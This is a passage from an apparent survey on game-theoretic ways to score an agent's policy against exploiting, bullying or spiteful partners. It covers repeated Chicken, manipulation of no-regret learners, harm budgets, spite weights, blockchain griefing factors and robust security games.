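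This defence applies to a designer who can still choose the policy, but a tester who has to score the even mix as it stands must still pick a convention. Sometimes no small change of policy helps, as *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* also warns. Suppose the partner in the running example had another reply, Litter, that always gave it the same payoff as Share but gave the agent 1 less. The partner would then be indifferent between Share and Litter whatever the agent did. Reporting the agent's payoff under both conventions shows the effect of this indifference, but gives a range instead of a single number.

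### A bully in the game of Chicken

When players meet repeatedly, a policy can respond to earlier rounds, and a partner can choose its behaviour to influence the agent's. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) illustrates the danger of such influence with a version of Chicken. Here the first action is called Yield and the second Insist.

| Agent's action | Partner plays Yield | Partner plays Insist |
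|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Insist | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the agent learns a best response to whatever the partner keeps doing. A partner that knows this can commit to Insist. The agent then learns to yield and gets 0.25 a round, while the partner gets 1.

The agent's security value is also 0.25, since yielding guarantees that much and a partner that insists can prevent the agent from getting more. Comparing the agent's payoff with its security value would therefore show no shortfall. The agent also has zero regret, because yielding is the best reply to a partner that always insists. Both tests take the partner's behaviour as given, but the partner insists only because the agent's algorithm rewards it for doing so.

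DiGiovanni and Tewari compare this outcome with the egalitarian solution. This is the pair of average payoffs that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values, chosen from the pairs they could reach by coordinating. In Chicken, the players reach it by taking turns insisting, which gives each 0.625. Relative to this baseline, the committed partner gains 0.375 and the agent loses 0.375.

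Their definition of non-exploitability concerns partners with bounded memory, which follow a fixed rule that depends only on recent rounds. Choose a fair payoff V for the agent, such as 0.625 in Chicken, and a small margin η. For a given partner, let

- b be the highest average payoff the agent could reach against it,
- m be the partner's average payoff when the agent plays its maximin policy, and
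- e be the partner's egalitarian payoff.

An algorithm is (V, η)-non-exploitable if, whenever b < V − η and m > e, the partner's total payoff R over T rounds satisfies

T(e + c) − R ≥ kT for every c > 0 and all large T,

where k is a positive number that may depend on c. In words, if a partner prevents the agent from reaching a fair payoff, and would profit from an agent that merely protected itself, its long-run average must not exceed its egalitarian payoff. The partner that always insists meets both conditions, because b is 0.25 and m is 1.

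### Following, leading and punishing

DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), tries several strategies in a set order. It keeps each one for as long as the agent's average payoff stays close enough to a target, with an allowance for chance that shrinks over time.

| Stage | How the agent plays | Target for staying in the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | learns a best response | bully payoff |
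| 2 | leads towards its own best terms | bully payoff |
| 3 | learns a best response | egalitarian payoff |
| 4 | leads towards the egalitarian solution | egalitarian payoff |
| 5 | learns a best response | security value |
| 6 | plays its maximin policy | none |

The bully payoff is the most the agent can get from terms it can enforce. When the agent leads, it plays its own part of the intended pattern. If necessary, it punishes a deviation by holding the partner to its security value for a few rounds. In Chicken, the agent doesn't need to punish the partner, because a partner that deviates from the turn-taking pattern already loses at least 0.25 in that round.

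The agent has two safeguards against bullies. While learning a best response, it switches to the egalitarian pattern if its average payoff is clearly below V. While playing its maximin policy, it switches to the egalitarian pattern for the rest of the game if the partner is earning more than its egalitarian payoff.

The main theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the agent's average shortfall from a benchmark shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. The benchmark depends on the partner:

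- Against a bounded-memory partner that allows the agent at least V, the benchmark is the best-response payoff.
- Against a partner that itself learns to follow, it is the agent's bully payoff if the partner accepts any terms, and the agent's egalitarian payoff if the partner insists on its own egalitarian share.
- Against an adversary that may play in any way at all, it is the agent's security value.

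The theorem also states that LAFF is non-exploitable with high probability, provided that it can enforce an egalitarian solution.

### Deterrence costs safety

The guarantee against adversaries covers only those that earn less than their egalitarian payoff, by a margin, while the agent plays maximin. In Chicken, the agent's maximin policy is to yield, and a partner that always insists then earns 1, so the theorem does not protect the agent from it. LAFF would settle into its half of the turn-taking pattern and yield half the time. The agent would average 0.125, half its security value, and the partner would average 0.5.

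No algorithm can both deter a partner that always insists and be safe from it. If the agent yields in a share q of rounds, the partner averages q and the agent averages q/4. Deterring the partner by holding it to 0.625 requires q to be at most 0.625, which leaves the agent with at most about 0.156. To be safe, the agent needs its full 0.25, so it has to yield every round, which gives the partner an average of 1.

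Deterrence is worth the payoff the agent gives up if the people who choose the partner's algorithm know what the agent will do and care about the result. If the partner insists on its preferred outcome because of a fault, or because its designer never checked how the agent would respond, the agent gives up that payoff without deterring anyone.

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in a tournament of eight algorithms. They averaged each pair's payoffs over 11 games and 50 trials, then recorded each algorithm's payoff against the partner that earned the most against it. The rows below show four of the algorithms as the first player. Bully commits to the terms that suit it best, Q-Learning learns a best response, S++ switches between leading and following, and M-Qubed is another learner.

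| Agent's algorithm | Partner that earned the most | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | Q-Learning | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| LAFF | LAFF | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| S++ | M-Qubed | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Q-Learning | Bully | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Bully scores highest because the measure assumes that the partner will give way, so a best-response test favours stubborn policies. Two Bullies playing each other averaged only 0.48 and 0.44, so a designer should also check how a policy does against a copy of itself.

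In the tournament, deterring Bully also lowered LAFF's own payoff. LAFF averaged 0.55 against Bully, 0.13 less than Q-Learning did, but it held Bully to 0.61 instead of 0.85. When DiGiovanni and Tewari simulated selection, with algorithms spreading in proportion to their success, LAFF on average took over the whole population. However, they measured success by the lower of an algorithm's average payoffs in the two seats, which penalises an algorithm that bullies its own copies.

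In three of the 11 games, contrary to the theorem, LAFF's shortfall against some of the partners the theorem covers kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the switching tests were hard to tune and that 200,000 rounds may have been too few. They also acknowledge that LAFF punishes some partners unnecessarily. While learning a best response, it considers only its own payoff, so it may punish a partner whose behaviour hurts both of them, even though that partner had no incentive to behave that way.

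### What a partner can take from a learning agent

An agent that learns as it plays changes its actions but not its learning algorithm, so a partner that knows the algorithm can use it to plan its own moves. Most of the research concerns no-regret learners. Regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of partner moves and the agent's total payoff. An agent has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Multiplicative Weights, a standard example, gives more probability to actions that would have earned more so far.

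In a zero-sum game, an agent with no regret is well protected. Some single action would have earned it at least the value of the game against the partner's average play, so the agent earns nearly that much, and the partner can't get much more than its own share. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) show in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* that against a continuous-time version of Multiplicative Weights, the partner's total gain above the value of the game is at most log(m)/η, where m is the number of the agent's actions and η is its learning rate. Playing in T separate rounds adds at most ηT/2 when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. With two actions, a learning rate of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the partner can gain at most about 119 above the value of the game in total, or 0.012 a round.

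In a general-sum game, the agent's low regret limits its own losses but does not directly limit the partner's gain. The partner's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by committing to a mixed policy to which the agent best responds. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a partner can secure very nearly this amount per round against any no-regret learner, as long as the learner has no action it could always replace without loss.

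An agent that waits to learn what its partner does lets the partner commit first. In the running example, a partner might share 51 percent of the time and take 49 percent. The agent then gets 3.02 on average from Open and 3 from Guarded, so it learns to play Open, and the partner earns 4.49. If the agent had committed first to playing Open 49 percent of the time, the partner's best response would have been to share, and each would have earned 3.49.

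The partner can't get more than 4.5 here, its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove that the Stackelberg value is the most a partner can get in constant-sum games and whenever the learner has only two actions. Their example shows that a partner can sometimes do better when the learner has three actions. The table gives the agent's payoff first, and ε is a very small positive number.

| Agent's action | Partner plays Top | Partner plays Bottom |
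|---|---|---|
| Left | ε, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Mid | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| Right | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The partner's Stackelberg value is 0. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the agent replies with Mid and the partner loses 2. If it plays Bottom less often, no reply gives the partner more than 0.

Suppose the agent always favours the action with the best record so far, as Multiplicative Weights and several other popular algorithms approximately do. The partner plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the agent settles on Left, which earns it almost nothing, while Mid's record falls steadily. When the partner switches to Bottom, Left soon falls behind Right. Mid now earns 1 a round, but it takes the rest of the game to make up for its first-half losses. The agent therefore plays Right for almost all of the second half, when the partner earns 2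 a round, which brings the partner's average over the whole game to about 1 a round.

The agent ends with an average of about 0, which is what it gets when the partner commits to its Stackelberg policy. Measured from that baseline, the partner gain is 1 and the own loss is 0. The agent did lose compared with playing Mid, which would have earned it 1 in every round where it played Right.

Swap regret measures this kind of missed opportunity by calculating, for each action the agent used, how much better some other action would have done on just those rounds. An agent with no swap regret would have replaced Right with Mid, and the partner's plan would have failed. Deng and colleagues prove that a partner facing such an agent can exceed its Stackelberg value by at most a vanishing amount per round. According to Assos and colleagues, Mansour and colleagues later showed that no other learning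 algorithms have this property in every game. However, the partner's advantage may take a very long time to disappear, as in an example from *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026).

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows how to compute, for any game, an upper limit on what a partner can earn against an ordinary no-regret learner. In every game, the partner can reach this limit against some no-regret algorithm, but in some games it cannot reach it against the popular algorithms that follow past averages.

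### Learners that nobody can manipulate

A learning algorithm is non-manipulable if a partner that knows it can do no better, in the long run, than play the same mixed policy in every round. Collina and colleagues extend the idea to several agents that face one partner, such as the sellers in their marketplace. A group of algorithms is jointly non-manipulable if, for every possible payoff function u₀ of the partner,

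best average u₀ from adapting ≤ best average u₀ from a fixed mixture + o(1),

where o(1) is an amount that vanishes as the game gets longer.

With one learner, the no-regret algorithms that meet this condition are exactly those with no swap regret. With several learners, it isn't enough for each to have no swap regret. If the learners shared private random signals, they could act as a single player, but competing sellers may not trust one another enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

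Collina and colleagues nevertheless construct algorithms that give each learner no swap regret and are non-manipulable when all the learners use them. In each round, the learners compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game based on how the partner has played so far. They need to know one another's payoffs but not the partner's. Average play over T rounds comes within √(2/T) of a set of outcomes in which the learners are in equilibrium with each other given some fixed mixture of the partner's actions.

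Collina and colleagues prove that if the learners had fast algorithms that were jointly non-manipulable and had no regret in every game, those algorithms would also find Nash equilibria quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible in general. Their proof takes any two-player game and adds a partner whose payoff is the amount that one of the two players could gain by switching actions. If the learners can hold this partner's average payoff close to zero, they must have been close to a Nash equilibrium in some round.

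Non-manipulability is much weaker than the fairness that DiGiovanni and Tewari require. In Chicken, an agent with no swap regret learns to yield to a partner that always insists. The partner then gets 1 per round and the agent gets 0.25, but this isn't manipulation, because the partner's policy never changes. Collina and colleagues value non-manipulability for its simplicity, since the sellers no longer have to anticipate a platform owner that keeps changing its behaviour.

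In games with private information or several moves, a learner with no swap regret can still be manipulable. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) proposes a stronger condition, no profile swap regret, that guarantees non-manipulability. The paper also proves that for any learner that clearly violates this condition, there is some partner against which the learner would have earned more by using an algorithm that satisfies it.

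### Unknown payoffs and small mistakes

A tester can compute a worst case without knowing what the partner wants, but needs to know this to compute a best response. In their talk *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Repeated Games*, Collina and Schneider show that an agent may learn little about the partner's goals from its own payoffs. They change the partner's payoffs in rock-paper-scissors so that it wants only to match the agent's move. The agent's own payoffs stay the same, but the partner now aims for draws.

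Inferring the partner's payoffs from its behaviour is risky too. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies partners that respond as if they had different payoffs to get the agent to commit to a policy that suits them. In the running example, a partner that always shared during testing might convince the tester that Open was safe.

Several researchers have studied agents that don't know their partner's payoffs exactly. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) assume that the agent knows only a probability distribution over the partner's possible payoffs. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) instead compares learning algorithms across every payoff function the partner could have. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it never earns the agent less against a best-responding partner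 and sometimes earns it more. The paper proves that no algorithm dominates one with no swap regret, but that in large classes of games, algorithms in a family that includes Multiplicative Weights are dominated.

Such comparisons leave many pairs of algorithms unranked. The agent's lowest payoff over all the partner's possible payoff functions would give a single score, but it would equal the worst-case payoff, because one of those functions is the negative of the agent's own. The best-response measure therefore differs from the worst-case measure only to the extent that the tester can rule out some of the partner's possible payoff functions.

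Another objection is that a small mistake by the partner can change the score abruptly. When the agent plays Open 49 percent of the time, the partner expects 3.49 from Share and 3.47 from Take. An exact best responder shares, which gives the agent 3.49. A partner that misjudged its payoffs by a little more than 0.02 would take, which would reduce its own payoff by 0.02 and the agent's by 0.98, to 2.51.

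*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* represents such errors with the quantal response, a standard model in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Suppose the partner chooses each reply with probability proportional to exp(5u), where u is its expected payoff from that reply. An agent that plays Open 49 percent of the time then averages about 3.02, barely more than it would get from Guarded. Playing Open only 30 percent of the time gives it about 3.23, because sharing is then clearly the partner's better choice. So the policy that looks best against a perfect exploiter is a poor choice against a slightly careless one. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) constructs a game in which the maximin policy also does badly against a slightly careless partner.

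Errors of this kind also affect testing, because in large games a tester has to search for the best response and may not find it. Assos and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to a partner's best plan against an agent that best responds to the history of play. Unlike an imperfect spiteful adversary, an imperfect exploiter gives no bound in either direction on the damage from a true best response, since its mistakes can leave the agent better or worse off.

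## Assuming a partner that will pay a limited price to do harm

A partner may be willing to give up some of its own payoff to hurt the agent, but less than a spiteful adversary, which gives up whatever it takes, and more than an exploiter, which gives up nothing. For example, someone who dislikes a store owner might spend an evening writing bad reviews but not a year's wages on ruining the business. A tester can describe such a partner by the total it is prepared to lose, or by how much it will lose for each unit of harm. The tester can also measure how much harm a policy allows per unit of the partner's own loss, without assuming anything about the partner's motives.

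### A budget for harm

The harm budget, written δ, is the most a partner will give up, compared with its best response, in order to hurt the agent. To score a policy π, the tester keeps only the replies that cost the partner less than δ and finds the agent's lowest payoff among them:

score(π, δ) = min u₁(π, j) over replies j with u₂(π, j) > max u₂(π, ·) − δ.

In the running example, the costs are as follows.

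| Agent's policy | Partner's reply | Cost to the partner | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Take | 0 | 2 |
| Open | Share | 1 | 4 |
| Open | Wreck | 5 | 1 |
| Guarded | Share | 0 | 3 |
| Guarded | Take | 1 | 3 |
| Guarded | Wreck | 2 | 0 |

Guarded scores 3 until the partner's budget for doing harm, δ, exceeds 2, and then 0. Open scores 2 until δ exceeds 5, and then 1. Guarded is therefore better up to a budget of 2, and Open is better above it. The guard lowers the budget needed for wrecking, because a partner that cannot profit from taking has less to lose when the store burns down.

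In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han, Wu and Xu apply this rule to Stackelberg games, with the agent as leader. They were concerned with mistakes. The leader may be wrong about the other player's payoffs, or the other player may misread the leader's policy or fail to find its best response, and the leader need not know which. Because the rule assumes the worst reply within δ, it also covers a partner that chooses that reply on purpose. A δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a leader's policy with the highest possible score and the worst reply to it within δ.

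Gan and colleagues prove that, because the rule says "less than δ", the agent has a best policy in every game for every positive δ. This could fail if the rule also admitted replies that require the partner to give up exactly δ. In one of their examples, an action would earn the agent 1, but the partner can make a harmful reply by giving up exactly δ. To rule out that reply, the agent would have to mix in a little of another action, so that the partner would have to give up slightly more than δ. The agent would always do better by mixing in less, but mixing in none would not rule out the reply, so it would have no best policy.

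### The best policy at each budget

The agent can do better than either pure policy by mixing them. The next table gives the best probability of playing Open at each budget, still assuming that the partner picks a single reply.

| Harm budget δ | Probability of Open | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 1 | (1 − δ)/2 | 3.5 − δ/2 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | (δ − 2)/2 | 4 − δ/2 |
| 3 to 5 | (δ − 1)/4 | 3.25 − δ/4 |
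| above 5 | 1 | 1 |

A more cautious store owner, who assumes the partner has a larger budget for doing harm, first guards more and then less. With a budget close to zero, the owner posts the guard about half the time, as against an exploiter. As the budget grows to 1, the owner posts the guard more often to keep stealing too expensive for the partner. Once the budget exceeds 2, the danger is arson, and the owner must guard less so that the partner has more to lose. Above 5, nothing deters the partner, so the owner doesn't post the guard and saves the cost.

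The agent's score here falls from 3.5, its Stackelberg value under the optimistic convention, to 1, its security value. Gan and colleagues prove that in every game the agent's best score stays between its Stackelberg and security values and never rises as δ increases.

They also show that the leader's score falls continuously as the budget δ grows, as long as δ is below a positive inducibility gap Δ. This gap is the largest margin by which the leader can make a reply the other player's best, whichever reply the leader chooses. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with its Stackelberg value. It can stay within this bound by mixing its usual Stackelberg policy with the policy that makes the desired reply best by the full margin, giving the second policy weight δ/Δ.

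Without Wreck, the running example has a gap of 1, because Guarded makes Share better than Take by 1 and Open makes Take better than Share by 1. The recipe then gives exactly the first row of the table. With Wreck, the gap is −2, because Wreck always gives the partner at least 2 less than its best reply. Analysts of ordinary Stackelberg games delete such an action. With a harm budget, they can delete it only while δ is too small for the partner to choose it, which here means up to 2. For larger budgets, the score can jump, as it does from 2 to 1 when δ passes 5.

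### How hard the calculation is

Scoring a given policy is easy if the tester has the full payoff table. Finding the best policy is harder, because the set of replies within the budget changes with the policy. The designer has to decide which replies to put outside the budget, and n replies can form 2ⁿ sets.

Gan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a policy guaranteed to come within 1/(2n) of the best score, so probably no efficient method exists. Their proof encodes a puzzle in which the solver must choose from a list of three-item sets so that every item appears in exactly one chosen set. Each of the agent's actions stands for one of the sets. For each item, the partner has a harmful reply that the agent can rule out only by often playing sets that contain the item. For each set, the partner has another reply that harms the agent if it plays that set with a small but noticeable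 probability. The agent must therefore play each set either often or almost never, and finding a good policy requires solving the puzzle.

Approximating the best score takes less time than computing it exactly. For any fixed accuracy, the paper gives a method whose running time grows faster than a polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. When δ is small compared with the inducibility gap Δ, a fast method comes within δ/Δ of the best score.

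A designer may also have to estimate the payoffs from noisy trials. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the designer can allow for the errors by computing the best policy in the estimated game for a slightly larger harm budget, δ + 2ε. Against a partner with budget δ in the real game, this policy scores at most 2ε below the best possible score for a budget of δ + 4ε.

### When the partner can randomise

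A partner with a budget of 1 cannot wreck a guarded store every time. If the budget limits its average loss, however, it can wreck the store half the time and share otherwise. On average, the partner then loses 1 and the agent's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5.

If the partner can randomise its replies, the two curves fall gradually instead of in steps. Against Guarded, the partner can wreck with probability δ/2, so the agent's score is 3 − 1.5δ until it reaches 0 at δ = 2. Against Open, the partner can wreck with probability δ/5, so the score is 2 − 0.2δ until it reaches 1 at δ = 5. The curves now cross at δ = 10/13, or about 0.77, instead of at δ = 2.

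Which crossing applies depends on whether the partner limits its average loss or its loss on any single occasion. A partner that meets the agent every day and can accept an average loss of 1 a day can wreck the store every other day. If the partner instead refuses to lose 2 on any single occasion, it will never wreck a guarded store, so the original steps are correct.

### A price for each unit of harm

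The spite weight, written λ, is the number of units of its own payoff that a partner will pay to take one unit from the agent. Such a partner maximises u₂ − λu₁, which takes these values in the running example:

| Agent's policy | Partner plays Share | Partner plays Take | Partner plays Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 4 − 4λ | 5 − 2λ | −λ |
| Guarded | 3 − 3λ | 2 − 3λ | 1 |

Against Guarded, the partner shares as long as 3 − 3λ is more than 1, so it switches to Wreck when λ passes 2/3. Against Open, the partner prefers Take to Share for every λ ≥ 0, and prefers Wreck to Take only when −λ is more than 5 − 2λ, that is, when λ is more than 5. Guarded is the better policy when λ is below 2/3, and Open is better when λ is above 2/3.

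At λ = 0 the partner is an exploiter. A very small positive λ changes its choice only when two replies earn it the same or almost the same, and it then chooses the one that is worse for the agent. As λ grows without limit, the partner becomes a spiteful adversary.

A partner with λ = 1 maximises its payoff minus the agent's. It wrecks Guarded because it then leads by 1 to 0, whereas sharing would give both players 3. Against Open, it takes, because taking puts it ahead by 5 to 2 and wrecking would put it behind. The agent's best defence is to post the guard slightly less than two-thirds of the time. The partner then still prefers taking to wrecking, and the agent gets almost 2.67 on average, compared with 2 if it never posts a guard and 0 if it always does.

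A budget and a spite weight can allow different replies. Suppose one reply lowers the partner's payoff by 0.1 and the agent's by only 0.01. A partner with a budget of 0.2 might choose it, but a partner with a spite weight would need λ above 10. If another reply lowers the partner's payoff by 4 and the agent's by 40, a weight just above 0.1 is enough, but a budget would have to exceed 4. A spite weight also requires a common scale for the two players' payoffs, while a budget requires only a scale for the partner's.

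### Harm per unit of cost

The harm-to-cost ratio of a reply is the agent's loss divided by the partner's loss, both measured relative to the exploiter's reply. When the partner plays Wreck against Guarded, the agent loses 3 and the partner loses 2, so the ratio is 1.5. Against Open, the agent loses 1 and the partner loses 5, so the ratio is 0.2.

These ratios are the slopes of the two curves for randomised replies. They are also the reciprocals of the two spite-weight thresholds, 2/3 and 5, because a partner wrecks when the harm it does for each unit of payoff it gives up is worth more to it than that unit.

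If we measured from Share instead, Wreck against Open would have a ratio of 3/4, and Take would have no meaningful ratio because the partner profits from it. Measuring from the exploiter's reply separates the harm a partner does for gain from the harm it gives up payoff to do.

Blockchain designers use a similar ratio. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers maintain in return for rewards, and a participant can often reduce others' rewards by giving up some of its own. Video-game players call such behaviour griefing. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the griefing factor to measure it. A system has a griefing factor of 2 if someone can cost the other participants $2 by giving up $1. Buterin's 2018 paper *Discouragement Attacks* assigns an infinite factor to harm that costs the attacker nothing or earns it a profit.

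George (2023), in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, points out that a designer can calculate the griefing factor without knowing why anyone would attack. If the factor is small, an attacker needs a large outside reward to make the attack worthwhile. *Casper*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, adds an "ulterior factor", which is the attackers' gain outside the system divided by their loss inside it. In the running example, a rival store would have to pay the partner more than 5 to burn down an open store but only a little more than 2 to burn down a guarded one.

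George also connects the ratio to the spite weight. He considers players who will grief whenever the ratio reaches some personal threshold, and shows that they have the same equilibria as players whose payoffs fall in proportion to what the others receive. The spite weight is the reciprocal of the threshold. In constant-sum games, the equilibria do not depend on the thresholds, because hurting the others and helping oneself are the same thing.

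Sometimes a designer cannot make every griefing factor small. In Ethereum, participants called validators vote on the latest block of transactions, and whoever produces the next block earns a reward for including their votes. A validator can hurt the producer by voting late, and a producer can hurt a validator by leaving out a vote that arrived on time. The system can detect that a vote is missing but not who caused it, so in both cases the validator loses the same amount, a, and the producer loses the same amount, b. The griefing factor is b/a for voting late and a/b for leaving out a vote, so at least one of them must be 1 or more.

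### A large ratio and a small harm

The ratio can be enormous when the harm is trivial. Cheung, Leonardos and colleagues (2021), in *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies*, study miners who compete for a fixed reward by spending money on computing. Each miner receives a share of the reward in proportion to its share of the computing. In their model, a miner that raises its computing by an amount x above the equilibrium level has a griefing factor of

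(n − 1) / (x · Σcⱼ),

where n is the number of miners, cⱼ is miner j's cost per unit of computing, and the total reward is 1.

Suppose ten miners with equal costs compete for $10,000. In equilibrium, each spends $900 and makes a profit of $100. If one of them spends another $100, its profit falls by about $1.10 and the other nine lose a total of $98.90, about 90 times as much. If it spends only another $10, it loses about 1.1 cents and the others lose $9.99, about 900 times as much, although the harm is only about a tenth as large.

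This happens because the miner starts from a best response, where its payoff curve is smooth and flat. A little extra spending therefore hardly changes its own payoff. Its loss grows with the square of the extra spending, while the others' loss grows in proportion to it. The same can happen in any game where a player can adjust its action slightly. Cheung and colleagues suggest allowing only deviations of a minimum size, or combining the factor with the total loss. A harm-budget curve does the latter by showing that one cent buys about $10 of harm and $1.10 buys about $99.

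Their model also gives a reason why a partner might act as if λ were 1. If a miner's extra spending costs each rival more than it costs the miner, the miner gets ahead of them all. An allocation is evolutionarily stable if no miner can get ahead of the others by changing how much they spend. When miners have equal costs, this is true exactly when every griefing factor against a single rival is below 1. The Nash equilibrium fails this test. In the stable allocation, each of the ten miners would spend $1,000, and together they would use up the whole reward. So if competition weeds out programs that fall behind their rivals, it need not favour exploiters. The effect disappears when each miner is too small to affect the total.

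### Tying the agent's loss to the attacker's

In a security game, a defender assigns a few guards to many targets, and an attacker who has observed how likely each target is to be guarded chooses one to attack. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, object that an earlier method, COBRA, protects the defender only against choices whose payoff to the attacker is within a fixed amount of the best available. If the attacker makes a choice just outside that range, the defender's loss can be arbitrarily large. The drop in Guarded's score from 3 to 0 is an example.

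Their own method, MATCH, replaces the cutoff with a maximum ratio β, which the designer chooses. The defender's loss from any deviation must not exceed β times the attacker's own loss from it. With β = 2, for instance, if the attacker loses 1 by deviating, the defender may lose at most 2. Setting β to 0 gives the maximin guarantee, and a large enough β gives the ordinary Stackelberg solution.

MATCH measures the defender's loss from a score γ, which it makes as large as the limit allows. Applied to the running example, this means that a policy's score is

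γ(π) = min [u₁(π, j) + β × (partner's cost of j)] over all replies j.

Guarded scores the lower of 2β and 3, and Open scores the lower of 1 + 5β and 2. Open scores higher when β is below 1, the two tie at β = 1, and Guarded scores higher when β is above 1. Each score comes from the reply that a partner with a spite weight of 1/β would choose. But MATCH credits the agent with β for every unit the partner gives up, so γ can be higher than the payoff the agent would receive.

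Pita and colleagues tested MATCH on volunteers recruited online, who chose which of eight gates to attack while three guards protected the gates. They kept β at 1 and compared MATCH with BRQR, which uses the quantal response to predict attackers' errors. In 100 new payoff settings, MATCH earned the defender significantly more in 42 and significantly less in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. BRQR's predictions did not fit the attackers' choices in 83 of the settings.

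A better model of the attackers reversed the result. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, assumed that people judge a target by a weighted sum of its guard probability, reward and penalty. A defender using this model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 settings and significantly worse in one. They then used the model to tune MATCH's β, trying 100 values between 0 and 5 and keeping the one with the highest predicted payoff. The tuned version beat the original MATCH in 6 settings and lost to it in one. Against the defender with the full model, it won in 2 settings and lost in 8.

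Both teams paid each attacker according to the attacker's own score, so most deviations were probably mistakes. When Nguyen and colleagues added the defender's rewards and penalties to their model, its predictions did not improve. The experiments therefore support limiting the harm-to-cost ratio to protect against careless partners, but they do not test how well this works against partners that want to do damage.

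### Earlier models

Ortega and Legg's scale between friendly and hostile environments also puts a price on harm, but in a different currency. In the model of Ortega and Legg, a hostile environment with baseline policy Q chooses the policy P that minimises

E[U] + (1/|β|) Σ P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z)),

where U is the agent's payoff and z ranges over the environment's actions. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far P departs from Q. The environment therefore pays for departing from its habits.

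In the running example, suppose the partner normally shares 98 percent of the time and plays Take and Wreck 1 percent each. At β = −1, it wrecks an open store almost as often as a guarded one (16 percent of the time versus 17 percent), although it gives up far more of its own payoff by wrecking the open store.

The penalty on the environment for departing from its habits can still change the agent's best policy. In one of Ortega and Legg's experiments, the agent chose among four arms with random rewards, and the arm with the highest average reward also varied the least. That arm was the best choice when the environment did not react to the agent. When the environment was friendly enough, arms with more variable rewards became better, because the environment could raise their averages for a smaller penalty. When the environment was hostile, the agent had to spread its choices across several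 arms.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, argue that earlier methods for training attackers relied heavily on the zero-sum assumption. To move away from it, they gave the attacker a different training goal and a new function to optimise, and report that it exploited its victims significantly better than the best previous attack. In a general-sum game, rewarding the attacker only for its own payoff should produce an exploiter, while subtracting λ times the victim's payoff from that reward should produce a partner with spite weight λ.

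### Choosing the number

All these measures require someone to choose δ, λ or β, and that choice can decide which policy wins. A designer could favor Guarded by setting the harm budget at 1.9, or Open by setting it at 2.1. Few testers have evidence precise enough to justify one value over the other, although experimenters have estimated spite weights in people.

Instead of choosing one budget, the tester can report the agent's score at every budget. If one policy's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, the designer can choose between them without knowing the partner's budget. If the curves cross, the designer needs to know only whether the partner's budget is likely to be above or below the crossing. For Open and Guarded with pure replies, this depends on whether the partner would give up more than 2 to burn the store down.

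Rough probabilities may be enough to choose between Guarded and Open. Suppose that no partner would give up more than 5 of its own payoff to do harm, and that a partner would give up more than 2 with probability q. If the partner always does the most harm its limit allows, the agent expects 3(1 − q) from Guarded and 2 from Open, so Guarded is better when q is below one-third.

In large games, a tester can trace the curve for randomised replies by training partners to maximise u₂ − λu₁, each with a different λ. The tester plots the payoff each partner gives up against the agent's payoff and joins the points with straight lines, since a partner can randomise between neighbouring replies. If training is perfect and the tester uses enough values of λ, this gives the exact curve.

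Imperfect training can make the agent look safer than it is, as in the worst-case test, but it can also make the agent look less safe. If the tester underestimates the partner's best-response payoff, every harmful reply seems to require the partner to give up less than it really does, because the tester measures the loss from too low a baseline.

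## Ruling out partners that sabotage themselves

A harm budget limits how much a hostile partner will give up. A tester can instead limit which policies the partner may use, by requiring that each would be a sensible choice against somebody. This rule allows a driver who never gives way, who may be trying to bully the other driver, because never giving way works well against anyone who always yields. It excludes a driver who steers into a wall, because doing so gains nothing against anyone.

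Lauffer, Shah and colleagues turned this view into a training method in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025). Adversarial training works in zero-sum games but fails in cooperative ones, because the adversary learns to stop cooperating and the victim can do nothing about it.

### Self-sabotage and the rationality constraint

A player can learn to sabotage itself when its training goal differs from its payoff in the game. Lauffer and colleagues define self-sabotage as behaviour that results from such a goal and goes against the player's own interest in the game.

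To prevent it, they let the adversary use only rational policies, meaning policies that are a best response to at least one policy the other player could have. The agent's score for a policy π is then

min u₁(π, σ) over partner policies σ that are a best response to some agent policy π′.

The partner may know the agent's policy π and pick the reply that hurts the agent most, provided that this reply would be the best choice against some policy π′, which need not be π.

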